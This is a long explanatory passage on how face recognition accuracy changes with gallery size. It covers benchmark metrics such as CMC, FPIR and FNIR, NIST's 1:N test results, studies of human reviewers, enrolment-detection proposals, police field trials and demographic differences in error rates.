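In *Predicting large population data cumulative match characteristic performance from small population data*, Johnson, Sun and Bobick model the shape of the CMC curve to estimate results for a large population from a much smaller one. Any such method relies on assumptions about lookalikes who may be missing from the small population.

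In *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019), Friedman and colleagues asked how much more information about each face a system needs to stay equally accurate as the gallery grows. They compressed FaceNet embeddings to a small number of components, starting with ten for a gallery of 1,000 people. The number needed to keep the same top-1 accuracy in galleries of up to 10,000 rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of gallery size. The equal error rate, a verification measure, stayed stable as the gallery grew.

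Accuracy depends on more than gallery size. In MegaFace's first challenge, entrants' top-1 accuracy with a million distractors was about 35% to 75%. But in a NIST test from about the same time, leading systems searched 1.6 million mugshots and put the right person in the top ten for 80% to 97% of probes. The mugshots were easier to match than web photographs, and ranking the right person in the top ten is easier than ranking them first. These results don't show how much each difference contributed.

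### The Boston Marathon search

Wang, Otto and Jain later tried a far larger search, using photographs of the two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013. Face recognition had not helped the police find the suspects. The researchers' system found a photograph of the younger brother, Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, at rank 1 in a gallery of 5 million faces from the web and at rank 8 in a gallery of 80 million.

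The fall from first to eighth is about what the gallery's growth alone would produce. Seven of the 80 million faces scored higher than his. If the smaller gallery were a random sixteenth of the larger one, it would contain none of those seven about 64% of the time.

The system used a neural network to quickly select a short list of candidates, and then a slower commercial matcher helped rank them. The whole search took one second for the smaller gallery and seven for the larger. The second step can't recover a person whom the first step left out, a kind of failure that a simple search doesn't have. The system's CMC therefore can't be calculated from the error rates of either matcher alone.

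One man's photograph is very little evidence of accuracy. The researchers also knew whom they were looking for. In the real investigation, investigators would have had to check the other candidates to know that the eighth was the right one.

### A crowd searches 10,000 faces

Miller and colleagues tested people on the same task. Because one person can't sort 10,000 faces by eye in one sitting, they split the work among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They chose 100 celebrities, half well known and half less so, and used one photograph of each as the probe, with 99 others as possible matches and 10,000 distractors from Flickr.

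In the first round, workers saw ten pairs of photographs at a time and clicked on those that seemed to show the same person. The researchers kept every candidate that received at least one click. In the second round, workers saw a probe with two of the remaining candidates and chose the one that showed the person in the probe. Three people judged each item in both rounds. To save money, the researchers ranked each photograph of the celebrity in the second round only against the distractors, not against the celebrity's other photographs. The experiment still cost $10,000.

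The crowd ranked the right person first 23.9% of the time and in the top ten 91.13% of the time. A random order would also put the right person in the top ten about 91% of the time with 10 distractors, but only 0.1% of the time with 10,000, so the crowd did very well by the second comparison. Fame made little difference to top-1 accuracy, which was 25.1% for the better-known celebrities and 22.7% for the others.

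The gap between the two results is unusually wide. If a system's scores for matching and non-matching faces formed two bell curves of equal width, a top-1 accuracy of 24% would correspond to a top-10 accuracy of only about 50%. Perhaps the workers were good at ruling out people who looked wrong, but three votes were too few to rank the remaining lookalikes reliably.

To check their website, Miller and colleagues also had ten workers judge each of LFW's 6,000 pairs, and the combined answers were 95.76% correct. People's accuracy, like a computer's, can look nearly perfect or rather poor depending on whether they judge one pair or search thousands of faces for the best match. FaceNet put the right person first about 75% of the time even with a million distractors, though the comparison with people is loose because FaceNet searched for a different selection of celebrities.

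### When a person reviews the list

A larger K helps only if someone can pick the right face from the list. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this with Australian passport photographs in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Passport offices run face recognition searches to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name.

For each applicant, commercial software searched a database of more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the trials, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They shuffled the photographs, then asked participants either to pick out the applicant or to say that the applicant wasn't there. For adult applicants, the earlier photograph was almost ten years old on average.

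In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each. They were right on 45.1% of lists for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. The second experiment compared untrained people with passport staff and allowed 18 seconds for each list.

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists as part of their work | 24 | 48.1% |
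| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The first two groups did slightly worse than someone who always answered "not there", who would have been right half the time. They scored well above the 11% expected from picking at random among the nine possible answers, but they chose the wrong person often enough to cancel out the benefit of finding the right one. Years in the job made no measurable difference for either the reviewers or the examiners.

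The examiners did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong people. They overlooked a matching face about as often as everyone else. Their average is less certain than the others because there were only seven of them. The experiment also can't separate the effect of training from natural ability.

In an earlier NIST test, the same software had placed the right person in the top eight for about 90% of searches among 1.6 million mugshots. White and colleagues suggest halving such benchmark scores to estimate the accuracy of the software and its user together. This is a rough guide, because their figure of about 48% combines lists with and without the applicant. Still, a top-8 accuracy of 90% doesn't mean that passport officers would find 90% of duplicate applicants.

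A larger database may also make the reviewer's task harder. Participants did worse than those in earlier experiments, where researchers had picked similar-looking people from much smaller collections. They were also more accurate with non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than with Caucasian ones (48.1%). White and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they suggest that gallery size may explain the difference. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the database contained many more potential lookalikes for Caucasian applicants.

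Better software can have the same effect. Argueta and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Clothier and colleagues gave examiners lists from older and newer recognition software. The newer software found more convincing lookalikes. With its lists, examiners picked the right person less often when that person was present, and they were worse at recognising when nobody on the list matched.

Longer lists can also make the people reviewing them less accurate. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested inexperienced people in one experiment and experienced reviewers in another, with lists of up to 100 images. In both groups, lists of 100 led to more false alarms and fewer correct identifications. People also took longer and felt less confident. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and people who didn't find a match soon often seemed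 to guess.

The chance of finding someone is the top-K accuracy multiplied by the chance that a reviewer picks the right face when it is on the list. With a million distractors, extending the example system's list from 10 to 100 candidates raises top-K accuracy from 95.7% to 98.9%. If reviewers pick the right face from a list of ten 60% of the time, the system and reviewer together find 57.4% of people. If the longer list lowers the reviewers' success rate to 55%, they find only 54.4%, despite the higher top-K accuracy. The longer list helps only if the reviewers' success rate stays above about 58%.

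White and colleagues put the applicant on half of their lists so that they could measure both kinds of error in a short session. In practice, matches would be much rarer. The researchers cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, so almost every list would contain only other people.

Top-K accuracy leaves out searches for people who aren't in the gallery. Bolle and colleagues adjust for this by multiplying the CMC by the share of probes that have a match. If half of the probes had no match, the example system's top-1 accuracy with a million distractors would fall from 86.5% to 43%. But this adjustment counts every search for an unenrolled person as a failure, even if all the candidates' scores are so low that an operator would rightly ignore them. Crediting the system for correctly returning nobody requires a score threshold as well as a rank.

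## Searching for people who may not be enrolled

A search that ranks a gallery always puts someone first, even when the person in the probe isn't enrolled. Open-set tests measure how often a system makes this mistake by mixing mated searches, for people who are enrolled, with non-mated searches, for people who aren't. A non-mated search is correct only if it returns an empty list.

Suppose a system runs three searches:

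| Person in the probe | Enrolled? | Top candidate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Ann | 0.72 |
| Bob | Yes | Bob | 0.48 |
| Cleo | No | Dee | 0.51 |

A closed-set test would leave Cleo out, and top-1 accuracy would be 100%. When the test includes Cleo, the system wrongly returns Dee. A threshold of 0.60 would remove that error, but it would also reject Bob's correct match. No threshold gets all three searches right, because Bob's true match scores lower than Cleo's false one. Top-1 accuracy doesn't show this problem because Bob's weak match counts as much as Ann's strong one.

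### FPIR and FNIR

NIST reports two error rates for open-set searches, the false positive and false negative identification rates:

FPIR(N, T) = (non-mated searches with at least one candidate scoring T or higher) / (all non-mated searches)

FNIR(N, R, T) = (mated searches in which the right person is outside the top R or scores below T) / (all mated searches)

T is the threshold, R is the number of candidates examined, and N is the number of people enrolled. In the previous section, N was the number of distractors, but the difference hardly matters in a large gallery.

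With a threshold of 0.50, the three searches above give an FPIR of 100%, because the only non-mated search returned someone, and an FNIR of 50%, because Bob's match scored too low. FPIR counts a search once whether it returns one stranger or 20, so R doesn't appear in it.

If scores are never negative, a threshold of zero accepts every candidate. FPIR is then 100%, and FNIR(N, R, 0) is one minus the top-R accuracy. A closed-set result is therefore one end of the open-set trade-off, where the system never reports that someone is missing from the gallery.

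### Investigation and identification

NIST distinguishes two kinds of search by their threshold. In an investigation, such as a search with a crime scene photograph, the threshold is zero and the system returns a fixed-length list. A person always reviews the list, so the relevant measure is FNIR at ranks 1 to about 50.

In identification, a threshold decides whether the system returns anyone, and people review only the exceptions. At a gym entrance, most visitors are members, so the correct result is usually one name. When the system searches a watch list or checks for duplicate driving licences, most searches should return nobody. For both kinds of search, NIST recommends looking at FNIR at a low FPIR.

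An office that receives 10,000 licence applications a day and reviews 50 candidates for each would have to look at 500,000 faces a day, nearly all of them of people other than the applicant. With a threshold set for an FPIR of 1%, it would review about 100 false alarms a day, plus the true matches, but it would miss the duplicates that score below the threshold.

### From one comparison to a whole search

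The independence model from the previous section also links FPIR to the false accept rate (FAR) for single comparisons. All N strangers score below the threshold with probability (1 − FAR)^N, so the probability that at least one reaches it is:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FAR)^N

With a FAR of one in a million and a million people enrolled, the second term is about e⁻¹, or 0.37, so FPIR is about 63%. At this FAR, which sounds very strict for unlocking a phone, nearly two out of three searches for unenrolled people would produce a false alarm.

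When FPIR is small, it is close to N × FAR. To keep FPIR at 1%, the FAR has to be about 0.01/N, so a gallery ten times as large needs a FAR a tenth as high. The example system gives these results:

| People enrolled | FAR needed for an FPIR of 1% | Threshold | Enrolled people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 95.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 4.75 | 89.4% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 78.9% |
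| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 5.61 | 65.1% |
| 12,000,000 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 6.03 | 48.9% |

The system's expected accuracy on correctly labelled LFW pairs is 99.865%, but with a million people enrolled, it finds the right person in only about 65% of mated searches (searches for someone who is enrolled). Its top-1 accuracy among a million distractors is 86.5%, so in about 21% of mated searches the right person ranks first but scores below the threshold.

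Relaxing the FPIR to 10% would raise the share found to 79%, while tightening it to 0.1% would lower it to 50%.

### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that false accepts are spread evenly over the searches. If some probes resemble many strangers and others resemble none, the false accepts are concentrated in fewer searches. Suppose the FAR is still one in a million on average, but every false accept comes from a tenth of the probes. With a million people enrolled, each of those probes would match about ten strangers and the rest would match nobody, so FPIR would be 10% instead of 63%.

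A small test that lacks relatives and lookalikes causes an error in the other direction, because their presence in a national gallery raises both the FAR and FPIR above the estimates from the test.

The software also might not run a search as N separate comparisons. In NIST's 2019 test, an FPIR of 1 in 400 meant about 828 false positives in 331,254 non-mated searches. Dividing 828 by the 8.6 trillion possible comparisons between those searches and the gallery's 26.1 million photographs gives a false match rate of about 1 in 10 billion. But NIST cautions that this figure is meaningful only for systems that make all those comparisons.

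A developer can also have the software adjust scores for gallery size. If the example system's gallery grew from one million to two million people and the threshold stayed at 5.61, FPIR would rise from 1% to 2%. If the software subtracted 0.12 from every score when the gallery doubled, FPIR would stay at 1% with the same threshold. But with the larger gallery, the share of enrolled people found would fall from 65% to 61%, and an operator who looked only at FPIR would not notice the drop.

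### Open-set searches on LFW and IJB-C

BLUFR, the protocol that uses all of LFW's photographs, includes a small open-set test. Each trial enrols one photograph of each of 1,000 people and uses their other photographs, about 4,350 in all, as mated probes. About as many photographs of people who are not enrolled serve as non-mated probes. The main result is the share of mated searches in which the right person ranks first and scores above the threshold for an FPIR of 1%. In BLUFR, this rate is also called FAR, so it is easily confused with the rate for single comparisons.

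In 2014, the best of the 21 methods Liao and his co-authors tried found 18% of the enrolled people. Yi and colleagues' network found 28.9%, far below its true accept rate of about 80% in BLUFR's verification test. With 1,000 people enrolled, an FPIR of 1% requires a FAR of about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times stricter than the 0.1% in the verification test. At that threshold, a system with bell-shaped scores and the same LFW accuracy would find about 40%, so the stricter threshold explains most of the drop.

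IJB-C splits its 3,531 people into two galleries, of 1,772 and 1,759, and searches for each probe in both. Each person is enrolled in one gallery and missing from the other, so the same probes supply both error rates. This keeps differences in photo quality between enrolled and unenrolled people from affecting the result.

The 30-point gap between Lin and Wu's closed-set and open-set results on IJB-C means that in at least 30% of the mated searches, the right person came first but scored too low to be accepted. Even with these small galleries, the threshold has to hold the FAR to about 1 in 175,000.

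### NIST's test with 12 million people

NIST tests far larger galleries in the one-to-many (1:N) track of its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Developers submit compiled software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developers can't see. NIST doesn't train or adjust the software. The 2019 report covers 203 algorithms from 51 companies and one university.

The main gallery holds mugshots of 12 million people from routine arrests in the United States. NIST ran 154,549 mated searches and set aside 331,254 people for non-mated searches. At an FPIR of 0.1%, the non-mated searches produce about 331 false positives, well above the 30 errors needed for a usable estimate.

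Other tests use a different kind of photograph. NIST (2021) added the visa tests to the evaluation, and Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* gives the size of the gallery used in those tests.

| Test | Probes | Gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | Mugshots | Up to 12 million people |
| Webcam | Small images from cheap cameras used in detention | Mugshots |
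| Profile | Side views at 90 degrees | Frontal mugshots |
| Ageing | Mugshots taken up to 18 years later | About 3 million people |
| Visa-border | Photographs from airport immigration lanes | 1.6 million standard portraits |
| Visa-kiosk | Photographs from registered-traveller kiosks | The same portraits |

The 2019 report also tested "wild" photographs from the web. Its error rates are old, but they show how much the result depends on the metric. The table gives the miss rate (FNIR) for a gallery with one recent mugshot of each of 12 million people. For each developer, it uses the versions NIST selected for that metric in October 2018.

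| Developer | Right person not ranked first, no threshold | Right person not found at an FPIR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 0.31% | 5.8% |
| Microsoft | 0.52% | 15.6% |
| Yitu | 0.55% | 11.1% |

Setting a threshold to limit false alarms makes the miss rates 19 to 30 times as high as in the first column, where all three systems look almost perfect and almost equal. It also reverses the order of Microsoft and Yitu. All three are still far better than the example system, which would miss about 65% at the same FPIR and gallery size.

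The length of the candidate list can also change which algorithm does better. With one or several photographs of each person in the gallery, one of NEC's algorithms missed 0.14% of people at rank 1 and one of Microsoft's missed 0.25%. When a match anywhere in the top 50 counted, Microsoft's missed 0.06% and NEC's 0.09%.

Photo quality matters even more. The next table gives miss rates for one algorithm from each developer, first by rank and then at an FPIR of 1%.

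| Photographs | Metric | NEC | Microsoft | Yitu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | Rank 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Mugshot | FPIR 1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Webcam | Rank 1 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Webcam | FPIR 1% | 1.3% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Wild | Rank 1 | 8.8% | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| Wild | FPIR 1% | 38.0% | 34.4% | 30.6% |

Of the three algorithms, NEC's was the best on mugshots when scored at a threshold and the worst on in-the-wild photographs under either metric. On webcam images, Yitu's was the best when scored by rank, and NEC's was the best at the threshold.

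Ageing lowers a person's score well before it drops them from first place. When NIST searched with photographs taken no more than two years after enrolment, a Microsoft algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.3% of searches, compared with 1.6% after 14 to 18 years. At an FPIR of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 2.7% to 25.9% over the same range. NEC's rose only from 0.7% to 2.7%, so a large loss from ageing was avoidable even in 2018.

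### The last few false alarms

Getting FPIR very low is hard because the remaining false positives aren't ordinary strangers. When the gallery held several photographs of many people, NEC's miss rate changed little until the threshold was strict enough to cut false positives to about 1 in 400 searches. At stricter thresholds it rose steeply, reaching 7.9% when false positives were limited to 1 in 1,000 searches. Of the nine leading algorithms NIST plotted, only NEC's and one other missed fewer than 10% at that limit.

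Twins cause some false positives. NIST enrolled one twin from a pair among 640,000 other people, then searched for the other twin. The score was very often above the threshold for an FPIR of 0.1%, though the algorithms rejected some fraternal twins, mostly pairs of a brother and a sister. NIST estimates that the full mugshot collection includes hundreds of thousands of twins.

A rough calculation shows that even a few twins could matter. If 2% of the 331,254 people in the non-mated searches were twins, and 5% of those had their twin in the gallery, there would be 331 such searches. If they all caused false alarms, they would account for every false alarm allowed at an FPIR of 0.1%.

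Some people are also in the database under two identities. If NIST uses one identity for a non-mated search and leaves the other in the gallery, a correct match between them is counted as a false positive. Better systems get more of these errors, as they do with the celebrities among MegaFace's distractors.

NIST notes that ten-finger fingerprint searches don't show the same steep rise in misses. More accurate face recognition software can help by raising the scores of poor or old photographs, but telling identical twins apart may require something other than a standard portrait.

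### The results in 2026

The leading company changes often and can differ from test to test. In February 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that Idemia led the mugshot test with 12 million people, CloudWalk led the visa-border, visa-kiosk and profile tests, and SenseTime led on webcam images. NEC led when the mugshots were at least 12 years apart.

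The article said that Idemia had correctly matched 99.88% of 12 million faces, but 12 million is the size of the gallery, not the number of searches. A miss rate of 0.12% would be less than half of NEC's 2018 miss rate if both were measured at rank 1, but about a fiftieth of NEC's if both were measured at an FPIR of 0.1%.

NIST closed its face tests until September 2025 to upgrade its computers and introduce new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). A change in a developer's score since then may come partly from the new photographs, which also makes scores harder to compare across years.

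In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in the visa-border test and in every mugshot test, including the one with 12 million people. This is the company's own summary, and a first-place rank doesn't show the size of the lead. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between developers were narrowing. On a test with 154,549 mated searches, the difference between miss rates of 0.12% and 0.14% is only about 31 searches.

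A month later, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose high on the 1:N leaderboard (Singal, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, 2026). Because rankings change so often, a buyer is better off checking the current miss rate for the relevant photographs, gallery size and FPIR than relying on a company's overall rank.

*NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October NIST set a minimum accuracy in one-to-one verification for new entrants to the 1:N test. The 2019 report already required developers to show high accuracy in verification first, so the change replaces a general condition with a definite standard. NIST's reason may be partly to save computation. Searching millions of faces takes so much computing that NIST had already suspended its searches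 of galleries with several photographs per person.

Verification tests can screen out weak software with little effort, but they can't replace the search test. A system can do well at a FAR of one in a million and still produce too many high non-mated scores to do well at one in a billion, which is roughly the FAR a gallery of this size requires.

### Hidden tests and public ones

Developers usually score their own systems on public benchmarks such as LFW, so they can publish the best of many attempts or train on people in the test. NIST's procedure makes both much harder, though a developer may have trained on some of its wild photographs, which come from the internet.

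Developers can learn something about the test even though its data is hidden. In 2018, each could send NIST up to seven prototypes and received technical feedback between the three rounds. A developer who enters repeatedly can gradually fit a system to the kind of photograph NIST uses without seeing the test photographs. Because the entries are prototypes, a customer needs to check that the product on sale contains the same algorithm.

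Public benchmarks are easier for outsiders to check. Other researchers found the errors in LFW and MegaFace because they could look at the photographs, but they have to rely on NIST to check its mugshots. When NIST examined the failures and removed side views, images without a face and clerical errors in the identities, NEC's rank-1 miss rate in a gallery of 12 million people fell from 0.31% to 0.13%, so more than half of the apparent misses had come from problems in the data.

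NIST's results also don't show why one system beats another, because developers don't disclose their methods or training data. This may not matter to someone choosing software to buy.

### Judging enrolment from the other photographs

NIST's tests and the public ones use a score threshold to detect that someone isn't enrolled. Two recent proposals use ranks instead. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) uses the ranks of the top-ranked person's other gallery photographs. Suppose a search puts a photograph of Ben first. If Ben's three other photographs rank 2, 3 and 6, the probe probably shows Ben. If they rank 90, 400 and 2,100, the first photograph may have come top only because of a similar beard or expression.

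The researchers tested the idea mainly on the MORPH mugshots. They ran two searches for each probe, one with four other photographs of the person in the gallery and one with none. They trained a small neural network to use the three ranks to decide whether the person was in the gallery, and tested it on searches it hadn't seen. For Black men, with embeddings from AdaFace, it was right in 97.74% of searches with the original photographs, 97.43% with blurred ones and 93.29% with ones reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. The person was in the gallery in half of the searches, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

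The method depends on a good recognition network. With FaceNet embeddings and the same reduction in size, accuracy fell to 50–54% because the ranks of the other photographs were almost random.

The researchers also compared their method with a score threshold, which was right only 71.35% of the time on the original photographs. But they had set that threshold for an FPIR of 1 in 10,000. The test weights the two errors equally, so if the threshold rejected nearly every unenrolled person, as intended, it accepted only about 43% of enrolled people. A looser threshold would have done much better, so the 26-point gap is weak evidence for the value of ranks.

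The method also requires the top-ranked person to have at least one other photograph in the gallery, and accuracy improved with up to four photographs in total. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each demographic group and each kind of image damage, so a police force would have to decide which one to use for a photograph that is both blurred and small.

### Judging enrolment from ten networks

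The second proposal needs only one gallery photograph per person. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), which shares three authors with the first proposal, searches each gallery with ten versions of AdaFace. They have the same design and training data but different random starting values. The rule counts the person in the search photograph as enrolled only if all ten versions rank the same gallery identity first.

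Every network should rank an enrolled person's own photograph first, but the networks should return different lookalikes for someone who isn't enrolled. On clear photographs, the ten networks' top matches included an average of 1.00 different people when the person was enrolled and more than four when the person was not.

The team tested 2,123 Black men from MORPH in all 36 combinations of nine galleries and four levels of image quality. They compared the rule with two thresholds. One was set in advance using clear photographs. The other was retuned for every combination to make the two error rates equal, which no real operator could do because it requires knowing who is enrolled.

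The table applies their rates for a gallery of 12,500 men, with two photographs each, to 1,000 searches. Of these, 100 are assumed to be for enrolled people and 900 for people who are not enrolled. Each cell gives the number of enrolled people accepted, then the number of unenrolled people wrongly accepted.

| Probe quality | All ten networks agree | Retuned threshold | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
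| Clear | 100 and 55 | 100 and 2 | 100 and 2 |
| Reduced to 18 × 18 pixels | 84 and 32 | 90 and 95 | 33 and 0 |
| Reduced to 14 × 14 pixels | 33 and 14 | 64 and 311 | 1 and 0 |

On clear photographs, the ordinary fixed threshold works much better than the rule. The rule's 55 wrong acceptances correspond to an FPIR of about 6%, far above the 0.1% or 1% at which NIST compares systems. Adding networks reduces the FPIR, from about 35% with two to 14% with four and 6% with ten, but each added network requires another search.

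On poor photographs, the fixed threshold rejects nearly everyone. Agreement between networks adapts better because it doesn't depend on how high the scores are. The threshold that balanced the errors varied from 0.296 to 0.519 across the 36 combinations, mostly with image quality, so no single value would have suited them all.

The team describes the rule and the retuned threshold as about equally accurate on poor photographs, which is true when half of the searches are mated, as in their experiment. If only a tenth were mated, about 70% of the rule's acceptances at 14 × 14 pixels would be of enrolled people, compared with 17% of the retuned threshold's. The rule also named the right person more often, with a correct top candidate for 97% to 99% of the enrolled people it accepted at this resolution, compared with 66% to 84% for the threshold.

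This still doesn't prove that agreement beats a threshold on poor photographs, because a stricter threshold would also accept fewer unenrolled people. A fair test would choose a threshold that gives the same FPIR as the agreement rule, about 1.6% at the lowest quality, and compare how many enrolled people each method finds. The closest published figure is for a threshold tuned to maximise accuracy, which accepted 46% of enrolled people but had an FPIR of 11%, so it doesn't show which method would find more at the same FPIR.

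The experiment also used artificial blur and shrinking, one demographic group and ten nearly identical networks. Its largest gallery had about 13,000 people, roughly a thousandth of the number in NIST's. The team acknowledges that a larger gallery makes the networks more likely to pick the same lookalike. Twins would be hard for either proposal because all ten networks might rank the enrolled twin first, and that twin's other photographs would probably rank close behind.

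## What benchmark scores say about real use

Nearly all the tests described so far run software on existing photographs. They measure how well the software compares those photographs, but not how often a camera fails to capture a usable face or what people do with the results. Measuring these two things requires trials with volunteers and records from live operation.

### Stored images, volunteers and live operation

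Tests on stored images are easy to repeat, and every system gets the same pictures. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports one such test, of the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The testers had photographs of 401 people, all hired extras or teenage police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. The right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. In two of the other three, the right person came second, and in the third, the software could not process the photograph.

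Those photographs were better than many that police have to work with. The faces were in focus, most looked straight at the camera, and there were about 200 pixels between the eyes.

In a staged trial, the organisers know who the volunteers are and when they use the system, so they can count the times it misses someone. The same 401 people also walked past police cameras during five live deployments in London in 2022. The organisers asked each person to walk past ten times and scanned a badge for each pass, so the count of passes doesn't depend on whether the software detected a face.

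The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested newer software on the recorded video, which came from a staged trial on real streets. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software found enrolled volunteers on 89% of their passes. The rate was 84% on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. This difference, which a test on portrait photographs could not have revealed, was statistically significant and slightly larger than the gaps between demographic groups.

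Even this trial covered a narrow range of conditions. All five days were bright and sunny, and the organisers asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones. Replaying the video also leaves out the officer who has to judge whether an alert is right.

Live operation involves the officer, real crowds and real watch lists. In *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, Liang (2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The system produced one false match and did not lead directly to any arrests. Even the 95% upper limit on the false alert rate is very low, at about 1 in 100,000 scans.

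The lack of arrests is harder to interpret. Few wanted people may have passed the cameras, or the system may have missed them. We can't tell which from live records because nobody knows who walked past.

| Kind of test | Missed people | False alerts | Cameras and lighting | Operators' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images | Counted | Counted | Only as far as the images reflect them | Left out |
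| Staged trial | Counted | Counted, but from few people | Included, for the days tested | Included if operators take part |
| Live operation | Mostly unknown | Counted if staff check every alert | Included | Included if someone reviews the decisions |

Benchmark scores don't reflect the mistakes people make before or after the software runs a search. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog post based on a Guardian article, summarises a police inspectorate's findings. Some users had searched with blurred photographs or photographs showing several faces. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on a match without making enough other enquiries.

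### Poor photographs

Police often search with frames from surveillance video, which can be dark, blurred or taken from above. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) tested the effect of such faults using images of computer-generated faces, which they could degrade in controlled steps.

They generated 50,000 faces and used a second program to label each one by race and sex. In each round, they enrolled 167 faces and searched with 167 others, 83 of which were altered copies of enrolled faces. They changed one property at a time: contrast, brightness, motion blur, head pose or resolution. An ArcFace network then returned every enrolled face that passed a fixed threshold. They ran 256 rounds with different random samples.

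Misses increased as image quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives were most common near the original quality and mostly declined as quality fell, although low contrast or high brightness could produce many of them. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate.

A fixed threshold explains much of this pattern. Damage to an image tends to lower the face's similarity to everyone, so fewer strangers reach the threshold, but fewer true matches do too. If an investigator uses no threshold, the lower scores don't keep strangers off the list, and the right person is less likely to be on it.

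The errors also differed between groups. False positives tended to be highest for Black women and lowest for white men, while misses tended to be highest for Asian and Black women. As the images got worse, the gap in false positives narrowed and the gap in misses widened.

The experiment is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size. Each matching probe began as a copy of the enrolled picture, so the two never differed in age, camera or hairstyle. Real searches would probably miss more people. A gallery of 167 also has few lookalikes. However, Cuellar and colleagues made the software continue even when it could not detect a face, which may have added errors that a real system would avoid by rejecting the image.

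They argue that face recognition is still more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, and cite false positive rates of 0.0001% for faces and 0.1% for fingerprints. This comparison is weak because the figure for faces comes from NIST's one-to-one test, where the tester chooses the false match rate by setting the threshold. It doesn't measure how often a search of millions of people with a blurred photograph would pick out the wrong person.

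Networks also differ in how well they handle damaged images. In the mugshot tests by Kevin Bowyer's group at the University of Notre Dame, described in the previous section, AdaFace handled shrunken images far better than FaceNet did.

One safeguard is software that rates a photograph's quality before the search. But Singal (2026) reports in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that poor quality scores did not always predict matching failures in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency. An operator who rejects every low-rated photograph may therefore discard some that a good network could match.

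### One threshold, different false accept rates

Most systems apply the same threshold to everyone. If the network tends to give pairs of strangers in one group higher similarity scores than pairs of strangers in another, the first group will have a higher false accept rate (FAR) at that threshold.

Suppose the example system's threshold is 4.75, which gives a FAR of one in a million. If non-mated scores within one group average 0.5 instead of 0, the FAR for that group is about 11 in a million. If they average 1, a shift of one standard deviation, the FAR is about 87 in a million. Even this larger shift would hardly be noticeable in a plot of all the scores.

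Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs of 8 million people in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. False positive rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three.

With good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the differences depend partly on how developers train their networks. Women had more false positives than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults did. However, some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives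 between groups.

Grother and colleagues point out that most academic studies hide the problem by reporting each group's misses at the same FAR, which gives each group its own threshold. NIST instead keeps the threshold fixed across groups. One experiment in NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) used a gallery of 800,000 Black men and 800,000 white men. The testers set thresholds for chosen false positive rates among white men, then measured both error rates for Black men at the same thresholds.

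The Cognitec software that put the right person first in 99.91% of searches also had very uneven false positives. At a threshold of 0.8, the National Physical Laboratory measured these rates in searches for people who were not enrolled:

| Group | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% |
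| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% |

The false match rate for Black people is more than 130 times the rate for white people, but that ratio is very uncertain. White people made up about 42% of the volunteers. If they also accounted for 42% of the 3,914 searches, their rate of 0.04% means roughly one false match. The same calculation gives about 60 for Black people. The test is still strong evidence of a large difference.

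At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches but found only 91.9% of enrolled people. It found 98% of enrolled Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. Raising the threshold removed the observed difference in false matches but left a difference in misses.

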